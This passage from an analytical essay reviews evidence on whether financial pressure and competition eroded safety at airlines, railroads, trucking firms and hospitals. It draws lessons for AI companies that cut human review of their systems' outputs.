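These findings are easier to reconcile if a high margin can be a sign of cut corners. An airline with revenue of $100 million and a margin of 3% can raise the margin to 5% by cutting $2 million from maintenance, which makes it look financially healthier while making it more dangerous. *Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025) reports that Noronha and Singal gave this as one reason why studies of profits and safety disagree. Their own study used bond ratings, which are harder to improve by skipping maintenance. *Economic pressures on airlines'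 safety performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) reports that their study linked weak finances to more accidents. If airlines in Rose's data raised their margins in this way, the true effect of financial pressure is larger than the estimates suggest.

Wang, Hofer and Dresner (2013) present the most serious challenge to the view that low profits cause accidents by reducing safety budgets. If that view is right, struggling airlines should invest less in safety, and lower investment should lead to more accidents. *Financial condition, safety investment and accident propensity in the US airline industry* tested both steps together and found that safety investment reduced accidents, but that an airline's financial condition had no apparent effect on safety investment or on accidents.

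Safety investment is hard to measure, which may explain part of this. Rose didn't model it because the available data couldn't accurately capture airlines' maintenance, the quality of their staff and equipment, or their procedures. An airline that schedules its pilots for longer hours becomes less safe without reducing its recorded safety spending. But the difficulty of measuring investment doesn't explain why Wang and colleagues also found no effect on accidents. Another study, *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA*, found some evidence that profits affect accidents when it also considered how full the planes were, but none when it considered profits and accidents alone.

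*Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* (Khadivar, Murphy and Walker, 2024), the broadest study, supports a link between financial pressure and accidents. It examined 372 airlines in 70 countries between 1990 and 2016 and found that profitable airlines had fewer accidents. *Flying safe*, which covers the same number of airlines and countries, found fewer accidents in countries with stronger law enforcement.

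But Khadivar and colleagues, who used international data, could not get each airline's number of flights, so they used its revenue to adjust for its size. This is a particular problem for studying price competition. If an airline cut its fares by 20% and flew the same schedule with the same passengers, its revenue and margin would both fall. It would then seem to have more accidents for its size, even though every flight was as safe as before. A price war could therefore make low profits appear to increase accidents even if no airline cut its safeguards.

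### Airlines close to their profit targets

In Rose's model, every point of margin matters equally. But when Peter Madsen, a professor of management at Brigham Young University, studied 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, he found that accidents were most likely when an airline's results were very close to its profit target, according to BYU. They became 7% less likely for every 10% that results were above or below the target. An airline 20% away from its target in either direction would then have about 14% fewer accidents than one exactly on target.

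Madsen's explanation is that people take risks to reach a goal, often without realizing it. A manager about to miss the year's target by $1 million can reach it by postponing $1 million of pilot training, but one about to miss it by $50 million would still miss it, and so has less reason to postpone the training.

This could explain some of the disagreement between studies, since the same fall in profits can have opposite effects. An airline that drops from well above its profit target to just above it becomes more dangerous, while one that drops from its target to far below it becomes safer.

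Although they seem to contradict each other, this pattern and the idea that firms near bankruptcy gamble with safety could both hold for different airlines. Madsen's targets reflect an airline's own recent results, so a rich airline that has a poor year can be far below its target without being near bankruptcy.

### Fuel prices and the number of competitors

An accident can reduce an airline's profits but can't change the price of jet fuel, so fuel prices are a useful test of cause and effect. Stamolampros compared fuel prices with the monthly number of accidents and serious incidents at US airlines from 1990 to 2014. A 10% rise in the price of fuel was associated with 8–9% more of these events three months later, or almost one extra event every two months.

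This effect is suspiciously large. Fuel makes up 20–30% of an airline's operating costs, so a 10% rise in fuel prices cuts the profit margin by two to three percentage points if fares stay the same. On Rose's main estimate, accidents should then rise by only 2–3%. The small-carrier estimate gives 6–9%, but Stamolampros's data cover large carriers too. The effect was also statistically significant only with a delay of exactly three months.

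Stamolampros then asked whether managers or demoralized staff were responsible. After fuel prices rose, inspectors found more workplace safety violations per inspection, while employees' online ratings of their airlines hardly changed. This points toward managers' decisions, although violations of rules that protect staff are an indirect measure of flight safety.

The same study measured competition with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Ten airlines of equal size give an index of 1,000 and five give 2,000, so a lower index means more competition. When the index fell by 1%, accidents and serious incidents rose by about 2.9%. The standard error was more than half the estimate, so this is at best weak evidence that competition makes accidents more frequent.

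The most direct study of competition is *Aviation Economics* (Sleiman, 2021), a doctoral dissertation at Georgia State University that covers 850 accidents and incidents at U.S. airlines between 1995 and 2018. A one-standard-deviation increase in competition multiplied the expected number of people hurt in each event by about 5.6. Sleiman concludes that airlines in less competitive markets reinvest part of their extra profits in safety.

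The dissertation's number is much weaker evidence for this conclusion than it appears. It measures how many people were hurt when something went wrong, but not how often things went wrong. If competition made accidents rarer but worse, this method would show only that they got worse.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. One standard deviation is about 147 points on the Herfindahl index, such as a fall from 930 to 780, and American competition authorities at the time treated any market below 1,500 as unconcentrated. A change that small is unlikely to increase injuries more than fivefold. The 95% range is wide, from about 1.2 times to 26 times, and a few disasters can dominate such an estimate. The aircraft was a total loss in 19 of the 850 events, and on average 94% of those on board died in those 19.

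The comparison also controls for differences between years, so it relies on monthly changes in competition within a year. Mergers and new airlines usually change a market over several years, and the method removes most of that change. The remaining changes could be partly seasonal, if airlines' market shares and the kinds of accidents they have both differ between summer and winter. Sleiman's result is therefore weak evidence that competition makes accidents more severe, and it can't show that competition makes them more frequent.

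### New airlines

Opening the market to competition also let in airlines with no track record. Savage compared new jet airlines with established ones and with commuter airlines whose aircraft had more than 30 seats.

| Events per 100,000 departures, 1991–95 | Accidents and incidents | Near collisions in the air | Pilot deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established jet airlines | 5.05 | 0.99 | 2.46 |
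| New jet airlines | 7.59 | 1.70 | 1.48 |
| Larger commuter airlines | 2.38 | 0.53 | 0.19 |

New airlines had 50% more accidents and incidents than established ones, but 40% fewer pilot deviations, in which a pilot doesn't follow a rule or instruction. An airline's rate of near collisions depends partly on how crowded its routes are, and the other aircraft may be at fault.

The 50% figure mostly reflects incidents rather than accidents. Large airlines had about three accidents per million departures in the mid-1990s, about 6% of the established airlines' combined rate of accidents and incidents. The new airlines' rate is based on only about 55 events in five years. Savage calls the analysis quick, and it doesn't adjust for differences in routes or aircraft.

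The grouping may also make new airlines look more dangerous than they were. America West entered the market after deregulation, but by 1991 it had become a major airline, and it appears in the table as established. If the better new airlines move into the established group as they grow, the remaining ones will look worse than new airlines in general.

Kanafani and Keeler compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones between 1982 and 1985. They could not show that the new airlines were less safe, and they found weak evidence that the new airlines spent relatively more on maintenance. But in 1996 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, found that jet airlines less than five years old had more incidents and faced more FAA enforcement actions.

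Inexperience can lead to accidents even without pressure on profits. Savage suggests that inexperienced managers may spend too little on prevention because they don't know how much is enough, and regret it when accidents come years later. A company using AI for the first time could make the same mistake by dismissing its reviewers before it knows how often the system errs.

### The likely size of the effect, and the AI firms most exposed to it

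The studies best support a moderate effect. If an airline's margin falls by 10 percentage points, its accidents probably rise by about 10%, and perhaps by 20–30% at a smaller airline. There may be no effect at the largest airlines. The results of Wang and colleagues are consistent with an effect close to zero at all airlines, but most of the other studies, including those with the most recent data, suggest a larger one.

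A 10-point fall in margin is also a large effect to expect from competition. The average small carrier in Rose's data for 1981–86 had a margin of about −1%, and the average large one about 2%. A price war that cut margins by four points would raise accidents by about 4% on the main estimate and 12% on the small-carrier estimate. Rose stresses that the link between profits and accidents is not an argument for or against deregulation, because you would also need to know how much deregulation reduced profits.

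These figures fit better with the view that rules and finances decide whether firms keep their safeguards than with the view that competition steadily strips safeguards from every firm. Pressure seems to matter most where firms have little money and inspectors pay less attention. Fear of losing their reputation may also have kept the large airlines careful, but the FAA probably watched them most closely, so the studies can't separate the effect of reputation from that of FAA oversight.

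The AI firms that most resemble the small carriers are those with little cash and little supervision. One example is a start-up that sells employers software to screen job applicants, has enough money for eight months and has never been inspected. A large bank that uses AI to approve loans is more like a large carrier, because it has reserves and already answers to banking supervisors. Small size alone is a poor guide, since the commuter airlines in Savage's table had the lowest rates.

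Operating margin is a poor guide to which AI start-ups are under pressure. Many lose money on purpose while they grow, and a company with a margin of −50% may be under no pressure if its investors have just given it enough cash for three years. The number of months its cash will last would be a better guide. Madsen's results suggest watching profitable companies too, especially any that could meet an annual target by cutting human review in the last quarter.

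The largest AI developers, like large airlines, can raise money more easily than a small airline could, but most of them have no regulator with the FAA's powers. The good record of large airlines is therefore only partly reassuring about large AI developers. The airline percentages may also understate the effect of financial pressure on an AI firm, because even a nearly bankrupt airline had to meet the FAA's minimum standards or risk losing its right to fly.

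## What airlines cut in maintenance, and what followed

Many airlines could legally cut maintenance because they had been doing more than the FAA's minimum standards required. By June 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Airlines flying lower on maintenance*, safety experts believed that airlines were often doing only the minimum. John O'Brien, safety director of the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, complained that airlines used to replace parts before they broke and now tended to wait until they did. The airlines replied that they were spending less because they had become more efficient. An industry spokesman added that an airline in a competitive market needs reliable aircraft.

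Both sides therefore agreed that spending had fallen, but they disagreed about whether passengers were any less safe. Aircraft engine service records are one way to find out.

### Longer gaps between engine overhauls

*Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?* (Kennet, 1993) examined the histories of Pratt & Whitney engines. After deregulation, engines ran for significantly more hours between major overhauls, even after Kennet allowed for other influences on the timing. Kennet found no increase in in-flight shutdowns as a result of deregulation. An increase would have been expected if the longer gaps had been dangerous.

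Kennet concludes that competition pushed airlines toward better-timed overhauls, which would mean the old intervals were wasteful. A second paper, *A structural model of aircraft engine maintenance* (Kennet, 1994), supports this. It models an airline that weighs the cost of an overhaul against the expected cost of running the engine longer, including the risk of failure. The model fitted 42 engine histories in the years after deregulation but not before. Airlines apparently began to minimize maintenance costs only once they had to compete on price.

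However, an airline that minimizes its own costs may still overhaul its engines later than is best for everyone else, because it bears only part of the harm from a failure. The same is true of a firm that dismisses its reviewers too early.

Airlines may also have used up a margin of safety without the loss appearing in the shutdown figures. If an engine can run safely for 12,000 hours, an airline that overhauls it every 10,000 hours instead of every 6,000 will see no more failures. But if a faulty part shortens the engine's safe life to 9,000 hours, it will fail before a 10,000-hour overhaul but not before a 6,000-hour one.

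Such failures would eventually appear in the data, but a small sample could easily miss them. In a set of engine histories with 20 shutdowns, chance would typically move the total by four or five, enough to hide a 20% increase. Better engines could also have hidden some harm. Moses and Savage noted in 1990 that the latest twin-engine jets needed much less maintenance than earlier models.

Accident records have the same weakness. Oster and Zorn (1987), in *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, counted every accident that began with an equipment failure, whether or not better maintenance could have prevented it. Better aircraft design could therefore account for part of the 71% fall described earlier. For engines, the evidence still favors Kennet's view that much of the old maintenance was unnecessary, though it can't rule out a smaller loss of safety.

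### What pilots reported

Pilots were much less reassuring. When the Air Line Pilots Association surveyed its members in June 1986, 10% of those who replied reported frequent pressure to fly in violation of the Minimum Equipment List, which specifies what equipment can be out of order without grounding a plane. Another 40% reported occasional pressure. About half also thought that their aircraft had too many postponed repairs.

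The union had reasons to want deregulation to look dangerous. Since 1978 its members' working conditions had worsened, their pay had grown more slowly, and airlines without unions had entered the market. Only 35% of pilots returned the survey, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. But even if none of the pilots who didn't reply had ever felt such pressure, more than one in six of those surveyed would have.

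In *The Effect of Airline Pilot Characteristics on Perceptions of Job Safety Risks*, a study the union helped fund, Moses and Savage sorted 1,474 pilots into 40 groups by employer and rank, then counted the years in which each employer lost money between 1980 and 1985. Among otherwise similar airlines, each extra year of losses raised by 12 percentage points the share of pilots who said they had seen the condition of their aircraft decline.

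Unlike a dislike of deregulation shared by all pilots, a grudge against particular employers could explain this difference, because airlines that were losing money often demanded pay cuts. Moses and Savage found mixed evidence for this explanation. Two large airlines with bitter labor disputes got poor ratings, but another with a history of unrest got the best ratings of all. Colleagues also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. When Moses and Savage used individual pilots' answers, they found no statistically significant relationships.

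The survey also conflicts with the accident studies. Pilots saw an especially strong link between losses and poor safety at the largest airlines, where Rose found little or no link between profits and accidents. The pilots may have exaggerated, or they may have noticed cuts that had not yet caused accidents. The survey is better evidence that struggling airlines cut maintenance than that the cuts made flying more dangerous.

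### Maintenance spending and contractors

Spending figures suggest that cutting maintenance can make airlines less safe. *The Effect of Line Maintenance Activity on Airline Safety Quality* (Rhoades, Reynolds and colleagues, 2005) found that higher maintenance spending at major US airlines was associated with more line maintenance, the routine work that keeps planes flying between major checks, and with better overall safety. This is only a correlation, and well-run airlines may spend more on maintenance and also be safer for other reasons. Spending is also a rough measure of care, since an airline that buys new jets can spend less on maintenance and be safer.

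An airline can also spend less by hiring a cheaper contractor. *The Impact of Offshoring Aircraft Maintenance to Foreign Repair Stations* (2018), a union paper, cites a study by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. The airlines in that study contracted out an average of 71% of their heavy airframe maintenance in 2007. In this work, mechanics take a plane apart and rebuild it. About 27% of the contracted work went abroad. The paper's figures imply that the airlines contracted out only about a third of their heavy maintenance in 2003.

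A small airline may get better maintenance by contracting it out than it could provide itself. Jin and Lu, in *A literary survey on the U.S. airline maintenance outsourcing*, explain that airlines tend to keep light maintenance in-house and send out heavy work, which needs costlier equipment and more specialized training. People Express, a low-fare airline founded after deregulation, hired United to maintain nearly all its aircraft. Oster and Zorn found that in 1979–85 equipment failures killed about ten times as many passengers per boarding at the smallest commuter airlines as at the 20 largest. They suggest that larger airlines could afford specialist mechanics and more spare parts.

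*Airline Maintenance Outsource Strategy and Aviation Safety*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, studied major US passenger airlines from 1995 to 2019 and found that contracting out maintenance had no effect on their accident or incident rates. Major airlines have so few accidents that the study could have missed a modest effect on accident rates, but incidents are more common, so an effect on them would be easier to detect. However, people in the industry interviewed for the dissertation said the oversight system was short of money and staff.

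### Two crashes that began with maintenance

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the 1996 ValuJet crash near Miami to a maintenance contractor, SabreTech. The contractor had removed old oxygen generators from three of the airline's jets. These canisters supply passengers' masks with oxygen through a chemical reaction that gives off great heat. According to AVweb's *Close-Up*, the workers did not fit the required safety caps, and a stock clerk labeled the generators "empty" without understanding the danger. SabreTech's staff then loaded five boxes of them onto a ValuJet flight as cargo. At least one generator went off and started the fire that brought the plane down.

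NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997) blames SabreTech for the packing, ValuJet for failing to oversee its contractor, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. ValuJet had audited SabreTech three months before the crash and kept three representatives on site, though their contract barred them from supervising SabreTech's workers. Most of the faults the audit found were in records and labels, such as spray bottles not marked with their contents. ValuJet asked for a written response within 30 days but still had none three months later. Its next audit of SabreTech was not due until 1998.

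ValuJet's audit is a warning for any company that pays another firm to review its AI's work, because an audit can confirm that a contractor has the right procedures without showing whether its staff follow them. The crash is weaker evidence against contracting out in general, because an airline's own mechanics could also have packed the generators badly.

The crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which killed all 88 people on board in January 2000, is closer to what Kennet studied because the airline had lengthened its maintenance intervals. In the tail of the plane, an MD-83, a large screw turns inside a metal nut to tilt the stabilizer, the small wing that keeps the nose level. The nut's threads wear away without grease. They failed in flight, and the pilots lost control.

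According to the NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean* (2003), Alaska Airlines greased the jackscrew every 500 flight hours in 1987. It lengthened the interval four times, reaching eight months, or about 2,550 hours, by 1996. Between 1985 and 1996 it also lengthened the interval between wear checks from 5,000 hours to about 9,550. The FAA accepted these changes. The manufacturer had also come to recommend greasing only every 3,600 hours, and had not consulted the engineers who designed the part.

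Each greasing took about four and a half hours of work. At the rate Alaska flew its planes in 1996, the longer interval saved about 28 hours of labor per plane each year. Across the 34 planes of this type it had in 2000, the saving was roughly half of one mechanic's working year, though the airline also gained from keeping its planes in service.

The longer interval alone was not enough to cause the crash. The NTSB concluded that grease lasted the full eight months on Alaska's other planes, since otherwise the whole fleet would have had badly worn nuts. On the plane that crashed, mechanics had skipped or botched the last greasing, and probably at least one earlier greasing too. One missed greasing leaves a plane flying for 1,000 hours on the same grease if the interval is 500 hours, and for 5,100 hours if it is 2,550.

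The longer gap between wear checks also removed a chance to catch the problem. In September 1997, mechanics found that the wear had reached the permitted limit and planned to replace the part. A later shift measured again, got a lower figure and returned the plane to service. The next check would have come about a year before the crash on the 1985 schedule, but the 1996 schedule put it about two months after the crash.

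Even this crash can't show how dangerous longer intervals are in general. Airlines inspected their planes of this type afterward, and The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) compared the results. Alaska had problems with six of its 34 planes. US Airways, which greased the screw just as rarely, had none in 62. If planes in both fleets had been equally likely to have problems, the chance of all six being Alaska's would have been about 1 in 700. So it probably mattered how well mechanics did the work, as well as how often.

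Investigators write reports about crashes, not about airlines that lengthened a maintenance interval and had no trouble. To estimate the risk of such a change, researchers need to know how many airlines made it and how many accidents they would have had anyway. A single investigation can still show how a cut causes harm. At Alaska, for example, figures for wear across the fleet could look normal while each plane was losing its protection against a mechanic's mistake.

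### Safety as a stock that runs down

Savage suggests that a failing airline can draw on the careful maintenance it did in better years, which treats safety as a reserve. John Nance, who wrote a 1986 book on the dangers of deregulation, argued that the whole industry had built up such a reserve, including well-maintained aircraft and workshops full of spare parts.

The idea works like a bank balance. If an airline loses a share *δ* of its stock each year and adds an amount *I*, then

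next year's stock = (1 − *δ*) × this year's stock + *I*.

The stock settles at *I*/*δ*, where *I* is yearly investment and *δ* is the fraction of the stock lost each year. Suppose the airline loses 20% of its stock each year and adds 20 units, which keeps the stock at 100. It then cuts its yearly investment to 10 units.

| Years after the cut | Yearly investment | Stock of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 20 | 100 |
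| 1 | 10 | 90 |
| 3 | 10 | 76 |
| 5 | 10 | 66 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 |

The airline gets the full saving from a maintenance cut in the first year, when only a fifth of the eventual loss of safety has happened. This makes the cut especially attractive to an airline that expects to close soon. If it closes after three years, it may never have the accidents its cuts would have caused. The low accident rates of the early 1980s are therefore weak evidence that failing airlines maintained their planes properly.

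But the theory can also become an excuse, since anyone who expects cuts to cause accidents can always say that too little time has passed. How long accidents could be delayed depends on how quickly the stock runs down. At 20% a year, about 1% of what airlines had in 1978 would have remained by 1998, and the rate of fatal accidents was still falling. Old investments can't explain the whole industry's record over two decades, though they can explain why a particular struggling airline stayed safe for a few years.

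### How to tell whether a cut in AI review is harmless

A company that cuts human review of its AI can claim, as the airlines did, that the old checks were wasteful. To show the cut is harmless, it has to measure the errors that reach users and find they have not risen.

The AI's accuracy alone doesn't determine how many mistakes reach users. Our reviewer catches 60% of errors, so when the AI errs 2% of the time, 0.8% of outputs reach users with a mistake. Suppose the company switches to a better model and dismisses the reviewer. Users see fewer mistakes if the new model errs 0.5% of the time, but a quarter more if it errs 1% of the time, even though it errs half as often as the old one. The saving might still justify the extra mistakes, but nobody can judge that without counting them.

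The number of errors that reviewers catch is misleading, because it falls to zero when reviews stop. The company needs people to check a large random sample of what users received. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, a rise in the error rate from 0.8% to 1% means ten errors instead of eight, which could easily be chance. In a sample of 40,000, it means 400 instead of 320, which is almost certainly not chance.

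Even a good sample could miss the kind of danger that built up at Alaska Airlines, where routine figures looked normal until a second thing went wrong. An AI company can look for this danger by planting errors, which Yin and colleagues suggest as a way to keep reviewers attentive. If either a clerk or an automatic limit would once have caught a planted payment error, and now only the limit does, the company has lost a layer of protection even though its customers have not yet seen any extra mistakes.

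## What happened when human crews and staff were the cost to cut

When an airline takes a person out of the cockpit, it loses someone who can catch the rest of the crew's mistakes. American airlines did this when they stopped carrying flight engineers, and accident rates did not rise. Other cuts to crews and staff have a less reassuring record.

### The third seat in the cockpit

The flight engineer sat behind the two pilots and looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces a long argument over whether airliners needed one. From 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board required an engineer on every airliner with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with a workload test, so a manufacturer could leave out the engineer if it showed that two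 pilots could safely do all the work. The FAA approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

Most airlines and manufacturers opposed a compulsory third crew member as early as 1947, three decades before airlines could compete on fares. The saving was attractive in any market, because if a plane flies 3,000 hours a year and an engineer can fly 750, the airline needs four engineers for that one seat.

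Unions delayed the removal of flight engineers more than regulators did. According to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, United received its first 737 in 1968 but had to fly 737s with three-person crews until 1981. Pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, went on strike over the third seat in 1977 and accepted two-person crews in 1979. Frontier Airlines' pilots had given up the third seat in 1976, two years before deregulation, so price competition didn't start the change, though it may have hastened it.

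In 1980 the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9, to fly with two pilots, and the Air Line Pilots Association objected. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that an agreement with the union averted a walkout in March 1981, and that President Reagan's task force followed. Its three members were a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general. The union told them that a third crew member was needed to watch for other aircraft, help when the workload suddenly rose, and take over some duties if a pilot fell ill. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had taken over the flight engineer's work, and that a bored third person could distract the pilots.

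The task force compared accidents on American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. It counted an accident as crew-related if investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accidents, 1971–80 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
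| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant, and most of it came from the Boeing 747, whose accidents were mainly injuries in turbulence. Flight length may help explain why the bottom row seems to favor three-person crews. Judging by the figures, their flights were about twice as long on average, and longer flights lower the accident rate per hour as well as per mile. McLucas and colleagues concluded that the data showed no safety advantage for either crew size.

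The conclusion was hard to test any further. Investigators had recorded what happened in each accident but had never asked whether crew size mattered. The results also depended on which accidents researchers excluded as irrelevant. An FAA study had found a significantly lower accident rate for two-person crews. When the task force applied the FAA's criteria more consistently, it excluded another 50 accidents. Two-person crews then had a slightly higher rate, but the difference was not significant.

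Engineers did catch some problems. In near collisions that three-person crews reported and had noticed in time to act, the third person saw the other aircraft first in 37% of cases, about the share expected if all three were equally watchful. Two-person crews also reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. McLucas and colleagues gave this little weight because the reports were voluntary and often didn't state the size of the crew. Any accidents the engineer's vigilance prevented were too few to show up in ten years of data.

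The task force judged the DC-9-80 safe with two pilots and expected the same of the Boeing 757 and 767, whose makers planned to automate much of the monitoring. It also urged the FAA to hire software experts and to make sure airlines kept up their standards despite pressure to cut costs "in the face of new competition".

Airlines went on to fly the 757 and 767 with two pilots, and the rate of fatal accidents kept falling. Better technology contributed to that fall, so the decline doesn't prove that removing the flight engineer was harmless. But even ALPA, the union that fought the change, now accepts it. *Aviation's Safeguard*, an ALPA paper, describes two-person crews as rigorously tested and proven safe. The union has a reason to say so today, since it is using that history to argue for keeping the second pilot.

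### The second pilot

On the longest flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that some can rest while two fly. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which could mean fewer pilots on long flights. Reuters reported in 2021 that Cathay Pacific was working with Airbus on such a plan. Pilots' unions see the proposal as a way to save on wages. ALPA's *Maintain Pilot Staffing Levels* says the proposal's supporters want to cut operating costs, and ITF's *Safety Starts With 2*, a campaign by an international transport union federation, calls it "cost-cutting sold as innovation".

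The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flying with two. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on a survey, interviews and flight simulator experiments. In the simulators, one pilot left the cockpit for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed.

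The research found that the second pilot does several jobs almost without trying. In one simulation study, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that the colleague next to them had fallen ill. The sensors that Rutten and colleagues examined were less accurate, especially when the illness was subtle. Pilots also check each other's decisions. In one experiment, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake was corrected only after the other pilot came back and they reviewed the decision together.

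A pilot who has just woken up can be groggy for up to 35 minutes, so a sleeping pilot is a poor substitute for one who is awake. The experimenters told newly woken pilots not to take part in decisions for 15 minutes, but most crews found this hard to follow in an emergency. Healthy pilots also go a little over two hours between toilet visits on average, and many would therefore struggle to last through a shift alone.

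In one favorable result, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had recently been asleep. But few pilots took part, and the pilot who had slept was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. The manufacturers also hadn't shared details of the systems they planned to use, so the research can't show that a future cockpit would be unsafe. EASA concluded only that, with current cockpits, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated".

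That was enough to stop the plan for now, because EASA puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the pilot. It wants new cockpit technology proven first on flights that still have two pilots. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency originally aimed to decide by 2027.

Europe's limits on how long pilots may fly also weaken the motive for the change. Rutten and colleagues expect little economic benefit unless Europe relaxes those limits too, and they found no sign that it would. With the limits in place, an airline would pay for new equipment and training but could save little on pilots.

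### Business jets with one pilot

Some American pilots have flown alone in planes designed for two. In 1984 the FAA began exempting older Cessna Citation business jets from the two-pilot requirement, partly to reduce operators' costs. Special training and checks were supposed to make up for the missing pilot. The FAA later gave exemptions to training companies, which could approve individual pilots to fly alone.

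The FAA started an in-depth review of these exemptions in 2024. It found incomplete records, training in unsuitable simulators, and examiners who had falsified records. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) reports that 13 of the 14 companies in one category lost their exemption or failed to get it extended. In September 2026 the agency announced it would end all the exemptions.

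Over 18 years, these Citations had about twice the accident rate of other Citations that a single pilot may fly without an exemption. AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) quotes the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, as comparing them with two-pilot flights, but the comparison in the FAA's notice doesn't measure what a second pilot adds, because all the planes in it had one pilot. The FAA also calculated the rate per aircraft, so planes that flew more hours would look more dangerous.

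The review is better evidence about what happens to the measures that replace a person. Poor training is harder to notice than a missing pilot, because someone has to check the records to find it. The training companies had no further contact with the pilots they approved, and a pilot might not know that an exemption had ended. Price competition had little to do with these lapses, since many owners fly these jets for their own use. Business aviation groups complain that the FAA has punished careful operators along with careless ones, and Bedford has agreed to keep talking to them.

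### The second person on the train

American freight trains commonly had crews of four or five in the 1960s, but most had only an engineer and a conductor by the 1990s. Radios and automatic devices on the last car had replaced the crew members who rode in the caboose. Railroad accident rates fell sharply over much of this period, mostly for reasons other than the smaller crews.

Some railroads then wanted to run trains with one person. They mainly cited positive train control, an automatic system that can stop a train before it passes a red signal or takes a curve too fast. In 2020, railroads finished installing it on the lines where Congress required it. Railroads compete with trucks on price, but profitable firms can want to cut staff as much as struggling ones do, and the largest railroads have typically had operating margins of 30–40% in recent years.

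Supporters of two-person crews often point to Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, where an unattended oil train rolled downhill and exploded in 2013, killing 47 people. Its only crew member had parked it for the night without setting enough hand brakes. A second person might have noticed, but Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size had contributed to the mistake.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person crew rule in 2016, while admitting that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more dangerous. It dropped the proposal in 2019 and revived it under the next administration. FRA's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) requires at least two people, with exceptions for one-person operations that don't pose significant safety risks.

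By 2024 the FRA was relying on a different argument. Logistics Management's *Federal Railroad Administration issues final rule on train crew size safety requirements* reports the FRA's view that, if there were no rule, a railroad could switch to one-person crews without properly assessing the risks or even telling the agency. This is a good reason to require an assessment and notice, but a weaker reason to require a second person on every train, because an assessment might show that some trains are safe without one. The rule's exceptions partly address this objection.

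The Association of American Railroads called the rule "unfounded and unnecessary" (Lassen, 2024, *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews*). Railroads immediately challenged it in court (Stephens, 2024, *News Wire top stories of 2024, No. 9*). The rule was still in the federal code on August 13, 2026 (eCFR, 2024, *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*). Neither side has good data on what a second crew member prevents, partly because so few large American freight trains have run with one-person crews.

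### Cheaper truck drivers

A truck usually has only one driver, so trucking companies cut drivers' pay rather than crew size. Before 1980, limits on competition let unionized companies pay high wages and pass the cost on to customers. Nancy Rose estimated that union truckers earned about 50% more than nonunion truckers under regulation, and that deregulation cut the difference to less than 30%. Price competition drove the cut more clearly here than in the other cases in this section.

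Low pay can make driving more dangerous. Experienced drivers leave for better jobs, and those who stay may drive longer hours to make up their income, especially if they are paid by the mile and earn nothing while waiting to load. Nothing replaced the experience and alertness that companies lost, apart from legal limits on driving hours, which tired drivers had a reason to break.

*Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety* (2006), by Daniel Rodríguez, Felipe Targa and Michael Belzer, tested the link between pay and crashes at a large trucking company that raised wages by an average of 39% in February 1997. It found that drivers who worked there both before and after the raise had fewer crashes at the higher pay. Better hiring can't explain this improvement, because these were the same people. Higher pay also led more drivers to stay, which reduced crashes further when those who stayed were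 older and more experienced.

Other changes at the company could still have contributed, and one company may not be typical. But an earlier study of many trucking companies by Belzer, Rodríguez and Stanley Sedo also linked higher pay to fewer crashes. Companies whose total pay and benefits were 10% higher had about 9% fewer. That comparison is weaker evidence on its own, since a well-run company may both pay more and take more care.

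These findings are compatible with the national fall in fatal truck crashes after deregulation, because the other improvements of those years could have outweighed the effect of lower pay.

High turnover gave the company a financial reason to raise wages. Recruiting and training drivers is expensive, so a company that loses most of its drivers every year can save money by paying them more. But that saving doesn't account for the harm crashes do to people in other vehicles, so the company may still pay its drivers too little.

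### Nurses and minimum staffing

In the 1990s, American insurers bargained hard over hospital prices, and many hospitals responded by cutting nursing costs. Some had less-trained aides do work that registered nurses had done. Nurses' unions in California campaigned for a legal minimum staffing level, and the state passed one in 1999. Since 2004, the law has limited how many patients hospitals may assign to each nurse. In general medical and surgical wards, the limit was six at first and five from 2005.

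The law clearly changed staffing. Linda Aiken and colleagues surveyed hospital nurses in California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania in 2006 and found that nurses on California's medical and surgical wards each cared for about two fewer patients than those in the other two states. Their paper *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (2010) estimated that matching California's staffing would have reduced deaths among surgical patients by 14% in New Jersey and 11% in Pennsylvania.

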